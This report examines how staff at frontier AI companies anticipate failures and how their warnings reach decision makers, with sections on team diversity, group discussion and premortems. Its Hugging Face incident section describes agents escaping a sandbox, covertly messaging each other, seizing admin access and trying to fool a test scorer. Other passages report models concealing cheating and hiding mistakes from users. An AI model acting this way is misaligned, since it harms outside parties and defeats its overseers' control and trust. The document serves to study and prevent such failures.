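# How teams at frontier AI companies anticipate failure, and whether their warnings reach decision makers

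## How a frontier AI project is organised, and how a worry becomes a decision

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are among the best known. Many teams work on each model, and their members often have views about what will go wrong with it, for example that a test environment will leak, a safeguard will not hold or a launch will slip. A failure mode is a specific way a system, test or project can go wrong. An expectation of failure is a person's belief about which failure modes are likely, and how likely they are. Insiders are current or former employees and contractors with first-hand knowledge of a company's AI development. They can form expectations that outsiders mostly cannot, because they see unpublished training logs, botched tests and internal messages.

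An expectation of failure becomes a concern when the person who holds it tells somebody else at work. To affect the work, the concern then has to reach a decision maker, a person or body with the authority to delay, change or stop it. It gets there through a channel, such as a line manager, a safety team, a hotline or the board.

### Who works on a frontier model

Companies draw the lines between teams differently, and one person may sit in two of them. Roughly, though, the work divides like this.

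| Function | What its staff do | What they see first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Train the base model to predict very large amounts of text and other data | Data problems, hardware faults, abilities that appear as the model grows |
| Reinforcement learning | Set the model tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns reward | Shortcuts and cheating, often before anyone has a formal test for them |
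| Evaluation | Measure what the model can do and how it behaves | Broken tests, surprising scores, signs that a model has gamed a test |
| Alignment | Try to make the model act as its developers intend | Deception, ignored instructions, gaps in the methods of oversight |
| Security | Protect the model, the company's systems and the test environments | Intrusions, odd network traffic, leaked credentials |
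| Policy | Write usage rules and deal with governments | Patterns of abuse, and what the company has promised in public |
| Legal | Interpret laws, contracts and duties to disclose | Liability, and incidents that few colleagues hear about |
| Product | Turn the model into a service and run the launch | Customer demand, complaints, deadlines |

Nobody in this table sees the whole project. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, gives a small example. In May of that year, during a training run, an agent (a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools) had to complete a spreadsheet. The task was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files that the agent could not open. The agent kept looking for a way through and tried to break out to the internet using one of the few services it could reach. A task designer looking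 at that run would find a broken task to repair, a security engineer would find a probe of an internal service, and an alignment researcher would find a model that treats a barrier as part of the puzzle. All three readings are correct, and all three are needed to see why the episode might matter. OpenAI later concluded that recognising such behaviour can require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the stage after pretraining in which developers shape much of a model's behaviour).

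### Who can stop a run, a test or a release

Stopping a single test is usually a minor decision. The researcher who started it can end it, and so can the engineers on call when an alarm goes off. Halting a large training run costs far more, and the research leaders make that decision. Deciding on a release involves even more of the company.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework (a company's published rules on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards) with two thresholds. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating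 our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, but the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation and so has the power to block a release. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

The arrangements have since grown stricter. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own employees, and another before public release. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, but does not promise that it will. The August report sets a more specific rule for tests and training runs. When automated monitors flag something severe, they page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively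 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The people who make decisions in practice can differ from those with formal authority. A worried engineer needs to know who they are and will not find this in a framework document. In New York Times reporting that DT Next republished, OpenAI employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. The claim deserves some caution because the employees were unnamed and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright.

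OpenAI's case carries over to its competitors only in outline. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards for them, and some form of internal and external oversight. METR also warns that each policy is unique, so who has the authority to halt development must be established company by company.

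Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, draw on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power and recommend three separate roles. A risk owner is responsible for managing one particular risk. The board oversees senior managers' decisions about risk. An audit function, insulated from pressure by colleagues, can challenge those decisions. This separation tells anyone with a concern whose job it is to hear it and who can question the answer. They also want as much risk management as possible done before the final training run. A company can decide in advance how much risk it will accept, which measurements would show that a model exceeds that level, and which safeguards would then be required, so that only the measuring and the search for unforeseen risks remain. A concern raised at that early stage can change the plan, which is harder to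 do once a launch date is fixed.

### What can fail

Six kinds of failure come up again and again, and insiders in different jobs have very different views of them.

- **Accidents in testing.** A model does damage during an evaluation, or the test is set up wrongly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relate that Anthropic's models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet.
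- **Loss of control.** A model acts against its developers' instructions in ways they cannot readily detect or stop. Most known cases are small precursors. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes an unreleased model that, during training, passed on unauthorised instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. OpenAI cautions that such cases do not show how often models misbehave.
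- **Misuse.** A person uses a working model to do harm, for instance to mount a cyberattack or to make a chemical or biological weapon.
- **Security breaches.** An outsider gets into the company's systems. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron told the Times that a flaw they found in 2026 could have let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages.
- **Harm to users.** The product injures or misleads the people it serves. Models that hid their mistakes from users were among the cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026.
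- **Failure to deliver.** The model arrives late, performs below expectations, costs too much to run or does not sell.

The kinds overlap, and the label a company gives an event can determine who hears about it. OpenAI knew that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026 and did not disclose it. According to The Business Times, the company said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It then said it would write criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. When no category fits an event, nobody may be responsible for it. This is one reason Campos and colleagues want developers to start from broad published lists of risks and justify in writing any risk they leave out.

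Failure to deliver belongs in the list for a different reason. Commercial success and safety are separate questions about the same project, and a person can reasonably expect the first without the second. To take invented figures, suppose an engineer thinks a model has a 90% chance of selling well and a 30% chance of causing a serious accident in testing. These estimates are consistent, but if someone asks whether she is "confident in the project", she will probably say yes, and the 30% will go unrecorded. Acting on a safety concern may also cause a failure to deliver, as when OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The leaders who approve safeguards are usually also responsible for the launch date.

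### Four steps from a worry to a decision

Four things have to happen for a company to respond to a foreseeable failure, meaning one that somebody on the project could see coming: someone notices the failure mode, that person tells someone else, the warning reaches somebody with authority with its meaning intact, and the decision maker acts. If any of these steps fails, the result is the same as if nobody had foreseen the failure, but the remedy is different. For example, more testing will not help a team whose members keep quiet about what the tests found.

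An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the losses mount. Let the chance of noticing be 0.8, and let stating, passing on and acting each have a chance of 0.5. Then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

and the company acts on one foreseeable failure in ten. None of the four numbers is a measurement. They describe an organisation that is good at spotting trouble and middling at everything afterwards, which does not sound like a disaster until one multiplies. Perfect noticing would raise the result only from 0.10 to 0.125. Perfect passing on, with everything else unchanged, would double it to 0.2. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works on this part of the chain, because a responder who can pause a test does not first have to persuade someone higher up. A second channel also helps: if two routes to the decision maker each work half the time, and fail independently of each other, at least one works three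 times in four, and the total rises to 0.15.

Multiplying the success rates assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that whether one succeeds carries no information about whether the others do. Real organisations probably violate this assumption. A team whose manager punishes bad news is likely to be weak at all three of stating concerns, passing them on and acting on them. The multiplication is exact without independence if each 0.5 is the success rate among only those cases that survived all the earlier steps, but such figures are hard to get because they require following individual concerns from beginning to end.

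Dependence between the steps can raise the overall rate. Suppose the chance of noticing stays at 0.8, but the other three steps each succeed with chance 0.9 in half of all teams and 0.1 in the other half. The average for each of those steps is still 0.5. The good teams act on about 58% of foreseeable failures and the bad ones on fewer than one in a thousand, so the overall rate is about 29%, nearly three times the simple product. Dependence can also lower the rate. If people readily state minor concerns but keep quiet about grave ones, while decision makers act only on grave ones, the rate falls below 10%. Given only the four averages, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The calculation shows that several moderate losses add up to a large one, but it is a poor forecast for any particular company.

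The measure also doesn't count false alarms, so a decision maker who stopped work at every concern would get a perfect score of 1 for acting on concerns, even though they would never release anything.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. The agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, gaining administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters and downloading four private code repositories. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. METR's *Brief independent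 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, found the link to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data and later paused some of its training.

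OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. In that narrow sense the training had worked.

OpenAI staff noticed warning signs before the break-in. Around 26 May an internal team observed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the same service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that at that time the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent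 to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The agents were back on the open internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

The worst loss therefore came when the warning was being passed on, though the case also shows that the four steps are a simplification. The on-call staff in June were in effect decision makers, and they decided to continue. In July OpenAI acted on the part of the problem its leaders had heard about, a compromised service. They had not heard that agents were coordinating with one another, and the repairs did not prevent a new message board from appearing on 8 July.

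Most of what the public knows about these earlier weeks comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and obtained over a thousand transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover the training incidents in May or OpenAI's response, and they did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Two employees had also told executives months earlier that monitoring during tests was inadequate. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents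 breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but monitoring helps people notice problems, and people at OpenAI had already noticed early signals in May and June.

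## Choosing who is on the project

Which failure modes a project's staff notice depends on who they are. People with different training look for problems in different places. They also make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when somebody combines their judgements. These are good reasons to staff a project broadly, but varied job titles don't guarantee either benefit.

### What another opinion is worth

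Suppose that n people each estimate the same thing, such as the chance that a model will escape from its test environment. Every estimate contains an error. Let s² be the variance of one person's error (the average of its square, if overestimates and underestimates balance out), and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The error of the group's average then has the variance

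s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

The formula comes from the variance of the summed errors, which contains s² once for each of the n people and r × s² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing this variance by n² gives the variance of the average error.

If r is 0, the variance is s²/n and ten people are equivalent to ten independent judges. Suppose they share much of their training and data, so that r is 0.6. The bracket is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the ten are equivalent to 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent judges. If r is 0.2, the bracket is 0.28 and they are equivalent to about 3.6.

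Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps. A hundred people whose errors correlate at r = 0.6 are equivalent to 1.66 independent judges, and no number of them can exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67. Two people at r = 0.2 already reach 1.67. A varied team can do better even with weaker members. If each person at r = 0.2 has twice the error variance of each person at r = 0.6, the average of ten people's judgments still has a lower error variance in the varied team (0.56 against 0.64).

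These values of r are invented, and the formula leaves out any error that everyone makes on every question. If a whole company is too optimistic about its safeguards, averaging its members' estimates won't reduce that optimism.

Averaging people's answers works well for estimates, but when a team searches for failure modes, only one person needs to spot the problem. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will. If they all look in the same places, so that either everyone sees it or no one does, the chance stays at 30%.

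### Correlated errors among AI engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured correlated errors among people who write machine-learning code. About 400 engineers each built an algorithm to predict a person's maths test score from biographical details like those on a job application. Roughly four in five engineers came from a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and had little work experience. The rest were freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience. The engineers were 71% male, about half East Asian, and about 5% Black or Latino. Each algorithm then predicted scores for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

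The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, and another received data without that flaw. A third group got the flawed data plus a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased. The last group got the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples. The researchers also randomly varied incentives for good performance within each group.

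Cowgill and colleagues found that flawed data caused most of the biased predictions they studied. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code than others. But errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men were more likely to make the same errors, and averaging their predictions did not remove those errors. Averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy.

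The experiment therefore doesn't support hiring a woman in the hope that she will personally catch the bias, because the gain came from combining a woman's work with somebody else's. The engineers worked alone and a computer averaged their predictions, so the experiment leaves out the problems that can arise when colleagues have to talk to each other. It also concerned statistical predictions of test scores, which are weak evidence of how far a security engineer's expectations of failure overlap with an alignment researcher's.

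Instruction helped less than better data did. The simple reminder improved accuracy, mainly by reducing scatter rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

### Diversity against ability

Managers face a harder choice when the more varied team is made up of individually weaker people. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) argues that "diversity trumps ability", meaning that the varied team can still outperform a team of stronger individuals.

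Their simulation uses a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver is a list of three jump lengths, each between 1 and 12. It tries its jumps in turn, moves whenever a jump lands on a higher value, and stops when none of the three helps. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value. Over 50 trials, the ten solvers with the best individual scores reached an average of 92.56, and ten solvers drawn at random reached 94.53. The best solvers tended to have similar jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

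Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that

- no solver ever makes a solution worse;
- no solver finds the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution short of the best, at least one solver in the population can improve on it;
- one solver is better on average than all the others.

One group consists of the best N₁ of N solvers drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The other consists of another N₁ solvers drawn at random. With probability one, there are sizes N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, at which the random group does better. In the proof, a large enough random group contains every kind of solver, so it cannot get stuck below the best solution. If N is also large enough, the top N₁ are all copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck.

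In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected to the theorem's use of copies of the same solver. She illustrates the theorem with a die whose faces stand for six kinds of solver. Rolling it fifty times very probably gives a group that includes all six kinds. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty solvers very probably gives fifty copies of the best kind. The first group wins because it has the other five kinds as well as the best. Employers cannot hire copies of a person, and fifty real people would divide up the work. Thompson also showed that the theorem is false as printed, because it does not account for solutions of equal value, and she considered the corrected version trivial.

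Thompson also objected to the simulation. When she ran it with groups chosen for the greatest possible diversity, they did worse than the median random group, so she credited randomness with the result. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer, 2019) defends the original reading. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though he values her discussion of randomisation. Thompson seems to have overreached about randomness, because *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. It also reports that a condition about ties repairs the theorem. Her point about clones is much harder to answer. Even Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), who accept the proof in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem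 solving*, call the theorem a weak existence claim about very large numbers of solvers, from which nobody can responsibly infer how to staff a real team.

For staffing, it matters more whether skill carries over from one problem to the next. Grim and colleagues reproduced the Hong-Page simulation on 1,000 random rings, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. But the "best" solvers on a random ring are mostly lucky, because a list of jumps that does well on one ring is no better than any other on the next. When Grim and colleagues smoothed the values so that nearby positions were similar and success carried over between problems, groups of experts usually won. Reijula and Kuorikoski found that in nearly half of all cases the ten random solvers had all twelve possible jumps between them, which made their search close to exhaustive. Once they gave the ring some structure, ability won in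 small groups on simpler tasks, while random groups had a slight edge in larger groups on complex ones. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) uses different assumptions to prove the reverse, an "Ability Trumps Diversity" theorem.

Evidence from real teams suggests that diversity has a small benefit. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity were all associated with better performance on average, but every correlation was below 0.1, so each kind of diversity accounted for less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams. The link was stronger for complex or creative work. Looking for unknown ways a new model might fail is surely such work, although few of the teams studied can have been doing anything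 like it.

Frontier AI projects have some features that favour each side. Much of the expertise carries over from one system to the next, so a good security engineer will find holes in next year's system too. Failures that nobody has seen before are closer to the random ring. It therefore makes sense to require competence within each specialty and to avoid filling every seat from the same one. Hong and Page limited their claim to differences in how people picture and attack a problem. They warned that groups of people with different social identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating.

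### What groups fail to discuss

A team can have all the knowledge it needs and still miss the answer, because people in meetings tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose between three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points against four each for B and C. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member saw only two of A's eight good points but all four of his bad ones, while everyone saw all of B's good points and his bad points were divided among the members. Together, the four still had all the information, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile.

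When information was split among the members, discussion mostly failed to uncover candidate A's advantage. The groups tended to choose whichever candidate most members had preferred beforehand, and what members remembered afterwards suggested that discussion had sustained their lopsided impressions. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that fully informed groups chose A 83% of the time, compared with 18% for groups whose information was split.

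Stasser and Titus explain that this happens because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the choice they already favour.

The same thing can easily happen in a launch meeting. Six people might all have seen the good test scores, while one of them also knows that a safeguard fails in Portuguese, another that the monitoring tool was down for part of the test, and a third that a large customer plans to switch the safeguard off. Each fact seems minor on its own. Together they might justify a delay, but the scores are what all six can discuss. Adding a seventh specialist brings one more fact to the meeting but doesn't make the group more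 likely to hear it.

How well a group makes decisions depends partly on whether its members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everybody had the same clues. When the crucial clues were split between members, groups of people who knew each other did better, and so did groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the acquaintances pooled their information. Bringing in outsiders for their independence can therefore reduce how much information the group shares, at least until they get to know the others. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that members may also overlook less if they believe the question has a provably right answer. For example, people are more likely to look for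 evidence when asked whether an agent can reach the internet than when asked whether a model is ready.

### What training teaches people to expect

A person's training also shapes which failures they take seriously. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of opinion. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that somebody can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They believe that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

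The clusters partly follow occupation. Field asked for agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
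| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ most on the off switch and on whether the risks are overstated. They differ little on self-preservation, and industry staff were the least likely of any group to call safety work a waste of time. So the groups don't divide neatly into careless engineers and anxious safety researchers. An engineer who respects safety work but trusts the off switch will still put less effort into testing what happens when it fails.

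Many respondents barely knew the other camp's vocabulary. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In Field's detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or better (his abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all). Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Safety researchers, in turn, were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts.

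Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. He may be right, but people who find the worry implausible also have less reason to read about it, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. He tried to persuade respondents with a short passage on AI risk, but their views hardly changed, which gives some reason to doubt his explanation. The sample is also limited, since about 10% of those he emailed replied and only about ten respondents were safety researchers. Most of those researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study. Respondents answered before the incidents of 2026, which may have made some people less confident that AI systems can be switched off.

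Safety researchers differ in which AI risks they fear. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree that a misaligned AI could take over, and two explicitly rejected the idea. Others feared misuse or a slow collapse of human institutions. When asked about their field's mistakes, they named insularity, too much theory and too little independent thought, among other things. Such faults can lead researchers to make the same mistakes as one another, which is a problem for a company that hires them to supply a different view.

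Accounts from inside the companies are less rigorous but more recent. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun described long off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier companies. She had asked them how an ordinary 17-year-old should prepare for the future. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, had no idea and expected many jobs to disappear. A politically mixed team would apparently add little on that subject.

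Sun also met a few influential people in AI, not necessarily company staff, who did not care whether humans stay in control, or preferred that they don't. She does not think this view is common in the companies, but it matters for staffing because someone who does not regard loss of human control as a failure has no reason to look for it. Her sources are anonymous and she did not choose them systematically, so her account can show that some people hold a belief but not how many do.

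### Staffing a red team

Red teams are paid to make a system fail, and they mostly find the kinds of failure they know how to look for. In January 2025 Microsoft's AI red team described what it had learned from attacking more than 100 of the company's products. Automated tools helped the team search more widely, but it still wanted specialists, in medicine or cybersecurity for example, to judge whether an answer was dangerous. It also needed people who knew other languages and cultures, and people who could tell how a chatbot's reply might affect a user in distress. A team of only penetration testers would struggle to judge that last kind of failure.

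The tests of 2026 were harder to oversee because AI agents did the attacking and people had to interpret what the agents did. After the alert of 27 June, the responders let OpenAI's hacking test continue. That was a natural choice for anyone thinking in terms of cybersecurity, because hacking tests produce strange network traffic. Someone who studies whether models work together against their overseers would care more that the agents were leaving each other messages. OpenAI conceded this when it later called for mixed expertise. Field quotes the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who similarly cautions that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert and that AI researchers are not automatically experts in AI safety.

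Companies also bring in outsiders, who have less reason to share the staff's assumptions or to care about the launch date. But outsiders need somebody to explain the set-up to them, and the break-ins by Anthropic's models followed a misunderstanding with one such partner. Employing excellent people at each organisation would not have prevented the accident. A company that adds a partner for independence should also name one person to check the whole environment.

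### Who joins and who leaves

People who think nobody should build frontier AI mostly do not apply for jobs building it, so their expectations of failure are missing from the companies' internal discussions. Reputation also affects who applies. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that it puts impressionable young people off safety work. She thought technical safety research was less affected, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have themselves warned about the dangers of AI.

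When the more worried researchers leave a company, its average estimate of the risk falls even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 30 put the chance of a serious accident at 40% and 70 put it at 5%. If half of the worried group leave, the average falls from 15.5% to about 11%. An internal survey would show growing confidence, although the system was no safer. The chance that a randomly chosen review panel of five includes at least one worried researcher would fall from 84% to 63%.

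Anthropic began with a departure of this kind. Its founders, including Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice president of research, left OpenAI together and started the company in 2021. Their move reduced the number of worried people at OpenAI but not in the industry as a whole. Anthropic's founding group had worked at the same company and drawn similar conclusions from it, and such a group is likely to have both shared commitment and a high r.

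Several people whose job was to think about failure left OpenAI in 2024. TIME reported that William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team (which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people), resigned in February. Daniel Kokotajlo of the governance team left in April, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly if it built artificial general intelligence. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, quit in May and said that safety culture had taken a back seat to products. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also left but had not given his reasons, so his exit may not have been a safety warning. In August Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. That is one former employee's count of a loosely defined group, and OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of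 its safety record.

Saunders joined OpenAI in 2021 hoping it would take on hard questions about who holds power once machines can do most work. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he said, the company's focus shifted from those questions to the next product. If he is right, people interested in the product were joining while people who had come for the questions were leaving, and each trend would make the other more likely.

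It is less clear how a departure affects the beliefs of those who stay. They may take it as evidence that something is wrong, particularly if they respected the person. They may also come to see the leaver as disloyal. When Saunders, Kokotajlo and others signed a public letter in June 2024, Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote that the letter had damaged the trust that safety work inside the company depended on. Staff who agree with him may share less with colleagues they suspect will leave soon. A company could at least find out how its mix of staff is changing by counting the safety staff who join and leave each year and asking each leaver which failures they expected.

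### Breadth on paper

Meta's rules for its chatbots show that a broad list of approvers can fail to stop a bad rule. Reuters reported in August 2025 on an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages allowing these conversations erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

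Most parents would have objected to the passage at once, without any rare expertise, so a lack of diverse knowledge probably does not explain its approval. Each approver may have checked a narrow question, such as whether a rule was lawful or whether engineers could apply it, and assumed that someone else was responsible for protecting children. They may have read only the parts of a very long document that concerned their own work. Or they may have seen the passage and accepted it under the same commercial pressure. Reuters' report does not show which of these happened.

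In each case the approvals were far from independent. When people from four professions review the same draft for the same employer and can see who has already signed, the formula's r may be close to its value for four people from one profession. A fifth signature would not have changed much. A reviewer with specific responsibility for children, who gave a written judgement before seeing anyone else's, would have had a better chance of stopping the passage.

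## Asking the team what could go wrong

Once a project has the right people, someone has to ask them what they expect to fail, and the method of asking affects their answers. In a premortem, the team imagines that its project has already failed. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team goes through a system part by part. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team examines who controls what, and what they can see while doing so. All three can be tried on the same case, a test in which an AI agent looks for software flaws inside an environment meant to have no internet access.

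### The premortem

In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a short exercise for a team that has just heard its project plan.

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally leave out as impolitic.
3. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others reads a different one, and they carry on until the list is complete.
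4. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing new algorithms for military air-campaign planners. In the premortem, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another organisation, a senior executive said that the project had "failed" because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

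The exercise is good at bringing out facts that only one person knows, which tend to go unmentioned in ordinary discussion. It helps much less with failures that nobody in the room can imagine. It also produces an unstructured list, so the team can't tell from it whether they have overlooked a whole part of the system.

### The evidence for premortems

In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, but did not assess whether they were good. The study therefore does not support the claim for which Klein cited it, that prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened, improves the ability to "correctly identify reasons for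 future outcomes by 30%".

Suppose a team lists ten possible causes of failure, four of which are real dangers, and a premortem raises the list to 13. If the three new causes are as likely to be real as the first ten, the team has found about one more real danger. If none of the new causes is a real danger, the team still has only four and has to pick them out of a longer list.

The stronger version of the claim has nevertheless spread into scholarly work. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper, reports the 1989 result as a 30% gain in accuracy. Mitchell and her colleagues had been more careful. The Journal of Accountancy quotes them as writing that looking back from the future "might improve decision-making".

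Better support comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Some teams learned ordinary brainstorming and others learned the premortem, and each then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and made more effective changes to the plan. The scenario was based on a real project, and they were also more likely to name serious problems that people had missed in that project. This result is the most relevant to AI companies because the experiment tested the quality of the answers and the participants were professionals. But there were only about 17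 to 25 teams, and they all worked on the same scenario.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, measured people's confidence in a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students judged a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and a method that made everyone doubt every plan would also do well on this measure. The recovery in confidence doesn't show that the solutions would have worked.

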